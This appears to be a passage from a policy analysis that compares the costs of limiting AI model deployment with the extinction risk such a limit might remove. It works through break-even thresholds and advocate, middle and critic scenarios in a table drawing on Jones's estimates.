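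A critic can argue that a cap on training alone leaves little danger for a deployment limit to remove. If the remaining risk is 0.1%, a limit that costs $1,800 per person has to remove 18% of that risk to break even. If the remaining risk is 0.01%, the limit would cost more than it was worth even if it eliminated the risk. Models that millions of people already use have not caused a global catastrophe, though the Hugging Face attack makes the danger harder to dismiss.

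The threshold is higher if the limit forgoes large benefits. The larger of the previous section's two GDP estimates was about $2.5 trillion a year, or about $7,400 per American. At that cost, the limit would have to reduce risk by 0.074 percentage points for each year it lasted, or 0.37 points over five years. It would have to reduce risk further if it also slowed growth permanently or delayed medical progress.

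The critics' best-supported argument is that the limit would do little to reduce risk, because some dangerous uses need little compute. The Hugging Face attack took very little, and a few answers to a would-be bioterrorist take even less. Suppose the remaining risk is 2%, and 95% of it comes from events that take little compute. The other 5% amounts to 0.1 percentage points, so even if the limit halved it, the reduction would be only 0.05 points. If monitoring and isolation could achieve four-fifths of that reduction at a lower cost, the limit would add only 0.01 points, too little to justify $1,800.

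*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes advocates' view that preserving a vast future matters far more than saving and improving lives today. The break-even calculation does not depend on that view, because it includes only people alive now. Adding future people lowers the threshold. Jones considers a modest version in which future generations count as one extra population the size of today's, and each of their lives is worth twice as much as a life today. The value of preventing extinction then triples, and the break-even threshold falls from 0.018 to 0.006 percentage points.

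### An advocate's, a critic's and a middle case

The pieces fit together as follows:

net benefit per person = (remaining risk × share the limit removes − risk the limit adds) × $10 million − added cost

The remaining risk is the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone under a training-only cap. In the table, a serving limit lasts five years. The advocate's cost comes from the previous section's example, in which the unused chips are never built and society loses $95 billion a year. The calculation assigns the whole loss to Americans. The annual cost per person is $1,800 in the middle case and $7,400 in the critic's. The risk figures are illustrative. The advocate's 10% is close to the published estimates of the risk from AI as a whole, the middle case's 2% is the top of the range in Jones's main simulations, and the critic's 0.5% is half of Jones's central value.

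| Input or result | Advocate | Middle | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk remaining under a training-only cap | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of that risk the limit removes | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Risk added, in percentage points | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Value of the net change in risk, per person | $100,000 | $3,000 | −$1,950 |
| Added cost over five years, per person | $1,400 | $9,000 | $37,000 |
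| Net benefit per person | $98,600 | −$6,000 | −$38,950 |

In the advocate's case, the limit is worth about 70 times its cost. In the middle case, it is worth only a third of its cost. In the critic's case, the limit would be a mistake even if it cost nothing, because it adds more risk than it removes.

The result depends on how much risk the limit removes. The limit is worthwhile at both the advocate's cost of $1,400 and the critic's cost of $37,000 if it removes a full percentage point, as the advocate assumes, but at neither cost if it removes only 0.0005 points. Economists could therefore narrow the range of costs considerably without settling the disagreement.

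Of the two factors in that figure, the share of the remaining risk that the limit removes matters more. Even with a 10% remaining risk, removing a thousandth of it is worth only $1,000 per person, less than the advocate's low estimate of the cost. In the middle case, the limit would break even if it removed 5% of the remaining risk instead of 2%. No published estimate of this share exists, and the evidence on agents, research and misuse is too weak to distinguish 2% from 5%.

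Two other choices could change the middle result. Counting future generations in Jones's modest way triples the value of the risk reduction to $9,000, which equals the cost. But if the limit left output permanently 1% lower after it ended, Jones's rule would require it to remove another 0.17 percentage points of risk, raising the break-even reduction to about 13% of the remaining risk.
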